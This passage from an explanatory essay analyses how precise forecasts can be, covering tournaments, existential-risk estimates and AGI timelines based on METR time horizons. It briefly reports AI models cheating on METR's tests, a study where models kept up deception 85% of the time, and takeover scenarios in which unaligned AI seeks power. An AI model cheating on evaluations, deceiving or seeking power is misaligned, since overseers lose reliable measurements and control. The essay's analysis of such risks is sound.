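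But the widths depend on the cut-off of 0.01, which the essay describes as probably arbitrary. In a comment on *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a reader calculates that the expected loss grows with the square of the noise when the noise is small. A cut-off of 0.0001 would therefore make every set of forecasts look ten times as precise, and the Metaculus noise would move a 50% forecast by only 1.5 points. niplav also doubts that a fixed cut-off makes sense, and suggests comparing the loss with that of a large, perfectly calibrated set of forecasts under the same noise. The method also worked poorly on small samples, and two ways of searching for the width gave 1.30 and 1.21 on the same test data.

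There is a more serious problem. Write x for a forecast's log-odds, and y for the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The logarithmic score is then

yx − ln(1 + eˣ).

Noise that averages zero leaves the first term unchanged on average, and the second term doesn't contain the outcome. The expected loss therefore depends only on the forecasts. Shuffling the outcomes at random would remove any information the forecasts contain about them, but the method would still give the same precision.

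This measure mainly reflects how extreme the forecasts are, since noise in log-odds hardly changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. This may be why the Good Judgment surveys appear the least precise. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. The rounding test has weaknesses too, but its result does depend on whether the forecast events happened.

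### Ranking forecasters

Tournaments are more often used to find out who forecasts best than how many digits to keep, and luck limits both in the same way. By the limit in *Who has the best probabilities?*, if two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 to be good evidence that one is better. Even if one of them always gave the true probability, the expected gap would be only 0.01, and she would need about 400 questions for it to reach two standard deviations. In two tournaments the article describes, the gap between first and third place was less than 0.01.

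*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives the chance that the more accurate of two forecasters gets the better score in a tournament of about 100 questions. The chance is about 75% if one forecaster is typically 15 points from the true probabilities and the other is typically 20 points away. It rises to about 92% if their typical errors differ by 10 points.

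Another way to find the number is to simulate a contest in which one participant knows the true probabilities. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) took the forecasts of the contest's actual winner as the true probabilities, drew match results from them and ranked all the participants again. The winner still needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of coming first. When the third-place participant's forecasts were taken as true instead, that participant needed about 1,024. The 2018 World Cup had 64 matches, so these are nine and sixteen tournaments' worth.

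*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* runs a similar test with 1,000 questions, adding noise to a perfect forecaster's log-odds and checking whether her scores become significantly worse. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected loss reaches two standard deviations when the noise typically moves a 50% forecast by about 8 points. Even a record of 1,000 questions, which is longer than most people will ever have, would often fail to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is off by 5 points.

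Winning a tournament is weaker evidence of accuracy when there are more contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with many contestants of varying accuracy. In a one-on-one contest, the more accurate person will probably score better. But the winner of a large tournament is unlikely to be one of the most accurate forecasters, even if some contestants are very accurate. Among hundreds of fairly good forecasters, somebody is likely to be very lucky and outscore the few best, whose luck is ordinary on average.

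Tournaments can still identify good forecasters as a group, even though the order within that group may mean very little. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. If the status were due to luck, only about 2% would have kept it. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

### Tests of AI forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* makes this point about forecasting models in general, since few people would be willing to make hundreds of forecasts. But each question still needs an outcome, and forecasting faster does not increase the number of independent outcomes.

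Two well-known tests are ForecastBench and Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments. Organizers of such tests can write questions by hand, which is slow, or use a program to generate them from regularly updated data such as economic indicators and sports statistics. Generated questions are plentiful, but they are often easy or strongly correlated. For example, one market crash may settle nearly all of twenty questions about whether different share prices will be higher next month.

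Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in 50 groups of 20, and the differences between two systems' scores are correlated at 0.3 within each group. By the formula for effective sample size, each group is worth about three independent questions, and the whole test about 150. With 1,000 independent questions, a perfect forecaster's expected lead over one whose forecasts are off by 6 percentage points would reach two standard deviations. With 150, the forecasts would have to be off by 16 points for the lead to reach that level.

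A test of this size can separate a good system from a poor one. If one system is typically 10 points from the true probabilities and another is 25, with independent errors, about 105 independent questions are enough to tell them apart by the same standard. If the errors are 10 and 12 points, it takes about 5,000. Luck can therefore easily explain the order of neighbouring systems on a leaderboard, even when it doesn't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

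Two systems trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes make the comparison less noisy, as they did for ECMWF's two ensembles, but also make the systems' agreement weaker evidence that either is right. Waiting for more outcomes can't lengthen a test indefinitely, because developers may replace both systems before the questions are resolved.

### Forecasts over many years

All of this evidence about human precision comes from short-range questions. The average forecast in the data of Friedman and colleagues came 76 days before its question closed. Rounding reduced accuracy about as much for the longer-range forecasts as for the shorter-range ones, but the paper says that the data can't show how rounding affects forecasts made several years ahead.

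Kokotajlo gives some reasons for optimism about longer-range forecasts. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. People who forecast well on some geopolitical questions also tended to do well on others, which suggests they had good general habits rather than tricks for one kind of question. But he notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

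Forecasters' good habits may carry over to long-range questions even if their precision does not. For the same cities, the Weather Channel's rain forecasts had skill on the day itself but none nine days ahead. Its success with same-day forecasts of 60% did not show how reliable a 60% forecast was when made a week ahead.

The earlier calculation shows how this could happen to a superforecaster. When true probabilities varied by 25 points from question to question and her errors were 8 points, one extra point in her forecast was worth about 0.9 points. For forecasts ten years ahead, the available evidence may justify much smaller differences between questions. If the probabilities vary by only 7 points and her errors are still 8, an extra point is worth about 0.43 points, which is less than half, so rounding would improve her scores. She could correct for this by making smaller adjustments,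 but she would need long-range results to learn how much smaller.

If she answers 400 ten-year questions today, she will wait up to ten years for her scores, and a single war or financial crisis could decide many of the questions at once. Her short-range record is good evidence that she can distinguish about eleven levels of probability on questions like those in the tournament, but it doesn't show how many she can distinguish on questions about catastrophes by 2100, like those superforecasters answered in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

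## Estimates of existential risk and the evidence behind them

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential for a good future. There are no past human extinctions to count, so estimates rely on humanity's long survival, arguments broken into steps, and forecasters' judgement. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), lists estimates of the risk from AI by 2120 that run from 0.0005% to 10%. The 10% includes permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction, which explains part of the gap but can hardly explain a factor of 20,000.

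### What human survival can show

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease produce a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The table applies this formula to our species and to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old.

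| Yearly extinction rate | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 82% |

If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the probability of our surviving this long would be less than one in a million, so we can be nearly certain that the rate is lower. We can rule out 1 in 87,000 with modest confidence. But our survival favors a rate of 1 in 10 million over 1 in a million by a likelihood ratio of only 0.98/0.82 = 1.2, slightly more than one dry year gave in the flood example.

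If two annual extinction rates differ by d, the likelihood ratio between them after t years of survival is e^(dt). After 200,000 years, this ratio reaches 20 only if the rates differ by at least 3/200,000, or 1 in 67,000 a year, which is also the upper limit given by the rule of three. If telling two rates apart requires a ratio of 20, the survival record can't separate any two that are both below 1 in 67,000.

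The longer record of our genus raises the likelihood ratio between annual extinction risks of 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million to about 6, but using it assumes that earlier human species faced much the same risks as ours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check their limits against mammal extinction rates and the fossil record of mass extinctions. The highest mammal rate they cite is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

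One objection is that only survivors can look at a survival record. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that can date its own fossils will find that it has survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this matters only if science could not have appeared much sooner. Suppose human species typically died out within 1,000 years, while science typically took a million years to appear. The few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and their scientists would find a record of about 1,000 years. So our record of 200,000 years is still evidence against high extinction rates. When science arrives by chance at a constant rate, the correction raises the limit of 1 in 87,000 to at most 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

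The reply fails if science takes a fixed time to develop. If it always takes 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of our record are informative, and even an annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 gives a 70% chance of surviving those. According to the paper, a fixed time is implausible because the timing of cultural change varied so much. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

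Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the objection more completely. He argues that our existence at this late date is itself evidence of low risk, because low risk makes it more likely that anyone is around after so long. He thinks the objection gets its appeal from examples like a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many are in the pond. The size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish, whereas our chance of being here depends on the risk. He also argues that a Martian, safe from anything that happens on Earth, should reach the same conclusion about Earth's history as an Earthling with the same records. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead take the existence of observers as given and correct for it. If the time needed for science varies as much as they think, the choice between the two approaches changes the limits by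 less than a factor of two.

### Why the record says little about new technology

Humanity's 200,000-year survival record can limit estimates only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that even natural hazards may be worse for a civilization with fragilities that earlier humans lacked. The limit still gives some guidance when modern conditions worsen a natural risk rather than create a new one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if natural disease now had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the longer record of the genus *Homo* applies.

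The relevant record for nuclear weapons covers only about 80 years. At 95% confidence, the rule of three excludes only yearly extinction risks above about 4%, which is higher than anyone had seriously proposed. Surviving those 80 years is only about twice as probable at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 1%. Past survival also can't show what an AI system capable of causing human extinction would do if it were built.

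Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have to use judgement to argue that human-caused risks are larger than natural ones. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand leads to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Both inputs are guesses, and the conclusion that the risk exceeded the natural limit would hold if either were four times too high, but not if both were five times too high.

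### Multiplying six probabilities

When there is no record, an estimator can break the catastrophe into steps and judge the probability of each. LessWrong's *Forecasting & Prediction* gives the example of forecaster Eli Lifland, who estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. "Aligning" an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its designers intend.

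| Step | Lifland's estimate | 5 points lower | 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands strategy | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to use it | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| It is hard to align | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Unaligned systems seek power and do trillions of dollars of damage | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 80% | 75% | 85% |
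| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Product | 35% | 24% | 49% |

Small errors in the same direction add up, so lowering or raising every step's probability by 5 points changes the product from 35% to 24% or 49%. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each step's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the product's standard deviation is also only about 5 points.

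LessWrong gives this cancelling of noise as a reason to expect decomposition to improve forecasts. But one person's errors on the six steps are unlikely to be independent, because someone too gloomy about technology in general will probably be too gloomy about most of the steps. In FRI's tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. That may partly reflect real links between the risks, but a general outlook would produce the same pattern.

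The steps follow the 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who put the risk by 2070 at about 5%. He calls this figure "highly-unstable" and, when he considers adding one or two percentage points, says that small differences are "in the noise anyway". A year later he had raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report.

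In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland went through the same steps for 2070 and got 30%, six times Carlsmith's original figure. Most of this gap comes from two steps. Carlsmith gave 40% to both alignment being hard and humanity permanently losing control, while Lifland gave them 75% and 80%. Decomposition helps by showing the two people what to argue about, but it doesn't make them agree. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall figures ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from a reviewer who gave those two steps 0.1% and 0.5%.

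Splitting the argument into steps may also push estimates down. Lifland thinks people hesitate to give individual steps very high probabilities because it feels overconfident. If six steps each deserve 99% and a cautious person gives each 90%, she gets 53% instead of 94%. He also thinks a list of steps towards disaster makes it easy to forget how many developers would all have to avoid it. Carlsmith accepts that long chains can mislead in this way, but replies that a claim that isn't split up can hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer steps, and in forms where readers estimate the chance of safety as well as the chance of disaster.

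### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts. They forecast individually, then discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

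FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results, and Hadshar gives those for AI. The table shows median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

FRI reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some of the reasons may be practical. Participants who commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week and teams of mostly anonymous strangers. About half of the experts dropped out. But FRI later brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to discuss AI, and traced much of their disagreement to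 basic differences in worldview.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, leaving the experts' median six times as high.

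Because FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay bonuses, for the later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The top fifth of experts on this measure gave a median forecast of only 0.24% for extinction caused by AI, close to the superforecasters' figure, but that fifth was just five people. Skill at predicting other forecasts is also not necessarily skill at predicting the future, and reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. The superforecasters scored better than the experts mainly because they predicted one another's views better, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

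The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a prominent concern. Recruiting experts in a different way might have produced a different median, though this doesn't show that these experts were wrong.

A reader of the announcement found the confidence intervals surprisingly narrow, since the upper end for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was only about twice the lower. Another commenter explained that these intervals measure only how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. Asking more superforecasters would narrow the interval, just as simulating more orbits narrowed the ±0.2% for asteroid 2024 YR4, but it would not add any information about extinction.

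### How the question changes the answer

FRI also surveyed the public and found that asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for the probability of human extinction this century and got a median estimate of 5%. This effect, at six orders of magnitude, would lower that estimate to 1 in 20 million. Coleman and colleagues warn that such estimates may depend heavily on the wording.

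The commenters disagreed about the cause. One suggested that people use percentages mostly for events between 5% and 95%, such as elections, and odds for remote ones, such as winning a lottery. Another suspected that the odds question drew lower answers because many of the sample probabilities shown with it were tiny. He proposed showing tiny examples with the percentage question and large ones with the odds question, to test whether the answers followed the examples.

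On either explanation, the effect is a systematic error, so surveying more people won't remove it. An FRI employee guessed that it affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker for superforecasters and still lower their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

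Question wording also affects specialists' answers, at least a little. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or something equally bad. The effect is much smaller, but the survey didn't compare odds with percentages.

### Whether such numbers should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as with rain, or by calculating from physical laws, as with an asteroid. Neither is possible for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament might give different numbers if FRI repeated it. They prefer policies that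 make sense across a range of possible risks.

A Metaculus staff member replied that everybody makes forecasts about AI, including people who call the risk "negligible", and that numbers at least make the claims clear. On this view, different results from a repeated tournament would be useful, because forecasts should change as evidence arrives. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was divided.

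The Ukraine question was resolved within three months, and the same forecasters had answered many other questions whose outcomes were known. An estimate of extinction risk by 2100 has neither kind of support. A change in that estimate may come from new evidence, different participants or different wording. To tell these apart, FRI would have to repeat the question with no new information, or change the wording for half of the participants.

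The reply also gives an example of how numbers help people learn from events. One person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The worried person, who had given the attack an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

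The sceptic's estimates are inconsistent. If she thought an attack had a 1% chance and would raise the risk of extinction to 1 in 1,000, her original estimate should have been at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times what she said. This supports the case for stating probabilities, because nobody could have found the error if she had said "extremely unlikely". But arithmetic of this kind can only show that her beliefs conflict, not which of them is wrong.

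Some decisions don't depend on settling the disagreement. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that work across a range of estimates. The disagreement does matter for measures with serious drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development, which might be justified if the probability is 10% but not if it is 0.1%.

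### Reporting belief and plausibility

"P(doom)" is a common informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number, because he thinks P(doom) mixes up randomness with ignorance.

You have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, measures your ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

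Lohn applies this to two groups of forecasters, a sceptical group that put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group that put it at 25%. He shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe.

| | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
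| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

In this invented case, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much is unknown. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the real groups for these figures. Lohn expects that they differ in belief too. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it.

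These questions are useful because a 25% estimate based on extensive evidence and one based on almost none call for different decisions about further research. Lohn's arithmetic is less secure, because it ignores the unknown part and divides the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence to get a probability. That is reasonable for a die if the unseen sides are probably like the seen ones, but for the concerned group it means extrapolating from the 0.2% they know to the 99.8% they don't. If we instead divided the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics' probability would be 25% and the concerned group's 50%.

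Combining experts' opinions requires similar choices. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign it to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Most people who estimate AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so an analyst would usually need a rule that finds a compromise between opinions without counting each one as new evidence.

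Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility because they have less practice. His main aim is clearer communication. Philosophers have a related proposal, imprecise credences, which represent a person's belief with a set of probability functions.

### Which differences the evidence can support

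Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower estimate will be only 1.11. Until then, evidence that separates the two estimates has to come from other events to which the two people assign different probabilities. The cyberattack would be one, since the second person considered it 80 times as probable as the first did. But it would mainly support her expectations about cyberattacks, which someone could share while considering extinction very unlikely.

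Events to which the two groups assign very different probabilities may be hard to find. FRI's working paper, as quoted in the comments on the announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI. When both groups give an event nearly the same probability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whether or not it happens. The groups could therefore remain as far apart as they were in 2022, even after years of such events.

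Evidence about the separate steps is more promising. The next table shows how probable each of Lifland's six steps would have to be to produce different overall risks, assuming all six are equally probable.

| Overall risk | Probability of each step |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10% |
| 0.1% | 32% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 79% |

Defending an estimate of one in a million this way requires six steps at 10% each, or a few that are close to impossible. If the first two of the six steps each had at least a 50% chance, the other four would have to average less than 5%. Even fairly rough evidence can therefore challenge such figures. Anyone who gives an estimate of one in a million must also be almost certain that their reasoning is sound, because even a small chance of a serious flaw could outweigh the estimate, as with the one-in-a-billion catastrophe report.

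With six equally likely steps, the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% correspond to 32% and 79% per step, which is also a large difference. But totals of 5% and 10% correspond to 61% and 68% per step. Telling those apart at a 5% error rate would take about 450 independent trials of each step, and most of the steps can happen only once. The whole difference could instead come from one step, such as whether the chance of humanity permanently losing control is 40% or 80%, and evidence might eventually settle that. But this evidence would show that the total was 10% and not 5% only if the probabilities of the other five steps were already well established.

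Laboratory experiments can provide many trials, but not of the steps themselves. Lohn mentions a study in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. A thousand independent runs could distinguish that rate from 81%. Turning the rate into a probability of catastrophe still requires judging how often such behaviour would occur outside the laboratory, whether people would notice and what they would do about it.

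## Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Unlike people who estimate extinction risk, forecasters of AGI can start from measurements, and each new AI model adds more. The best known series tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. These measurements are mainly evidence about the trend in that length. To forecast a date, a forecaster has to extend the trend, judge how success on test tasks carries over to real work, and choose a definition of AGI.

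### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than the time the AI spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

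METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β roughly 0.6. On this curve, the model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours.

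In March 2026 METR (2026) examined how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move such figures.

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
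| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and gave a lower estimate of its success on hard tasks.

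Task lengths are also imprecise. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed lengths, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

A large error in a model's measured time horizon has a relatively small effect on a forecast date. If horizons double every four months and METR overstates a model's horizon by a factor of two, the model is only four months behind where it appears to be.

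Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 because no data remain on several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Repeating the tests would not settle which figure to use, because the choice depends on what should count as success.

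METR was also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November, and its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

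### How the choice of years changes the date

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when horizons will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The table shows how long these doublings would take at the doubling times METR has found for different periods. METR published the 207-day figure in 2025, and the others come from its January 2026 update (METR, 2026).

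| Period | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, METR's 2025 estimate | 207 days | 3.9 years |
| 2019–2025, January 2026 estimate | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

The choice of starting year therefore moves the date by about two years. Statistical error adds further uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a wait of 2.0 to 3.1 years.

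The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. In January METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This brought the forecast date for a 2,000-hour horizon forward by about eight months, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

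Choosing which period to extrapolate from also depends on why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up a sizable part of their computing budget. Someone who accepts this explanation should give more weight to the older, slower trend.

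The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. A different test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change, so Epoch AI had limited power to detect one.

### Exponential growth or something faster

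Growth is superexponential, meaning faster than exponential, if each doubling takes less time than the one before. A short series of measurements isn't enough to tell whether growth is superexponential.

Suppose horizons have doubled six times in two years. In one model, every doubling took four months. In a rival model, the first doubling took 5.1 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The two curves start and end at the same points and never differ by more than 39% in between, which is less than the typical error in one of METR's horizons. But the next 125-fold increase takes 28 months in the steady model and 14 months in the accelerating one. The accelerating curve goes to infinity after 27 months, before the steady curve reaches a working year.

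Telling these curves apart at a 5% error rate would take about 140 AI models, if the errors in their estimates are independent and their release dates are spread evenly over the two years. This assumes that each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction at 95% confidence, which is a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the number of models to about 35. METR's January estimates included 11 models that were the best available when they came out.

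METR compared several curves on its six years of data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which is one form of superexponential growth. This is evidence against that particular hyperbola over those years, but not against milder acceleration or acceleration that began later. Growth that will eventually level off is just as hard to detect early. METR notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

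Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which each additional unit is the same amount of improvement. A higher benchmark score is evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better. Task length has natural units, since two hours is twice one hour. But going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than going from one-month to two-month tasks, so a straight line on METR's graph doesn't show that capability itself is growing steadily.

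AI now helps to develop AI, which is one reason to expect progress to accelerate. In November 2026 METR reported on how much this was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). If time horizons grew faster by the same factor, progress that would have taken 28 months at the earlier rate would take 21 months at the bottom of that interval and 9 at the top.

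Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Even a confirmed acceleration could have causes other than AI speeding up its own research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters for forecasts because AI that speeds up its own research could keep accelerating progress, whereas spending growth can't accelerate forever.

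### The AI 2027 model and its critics

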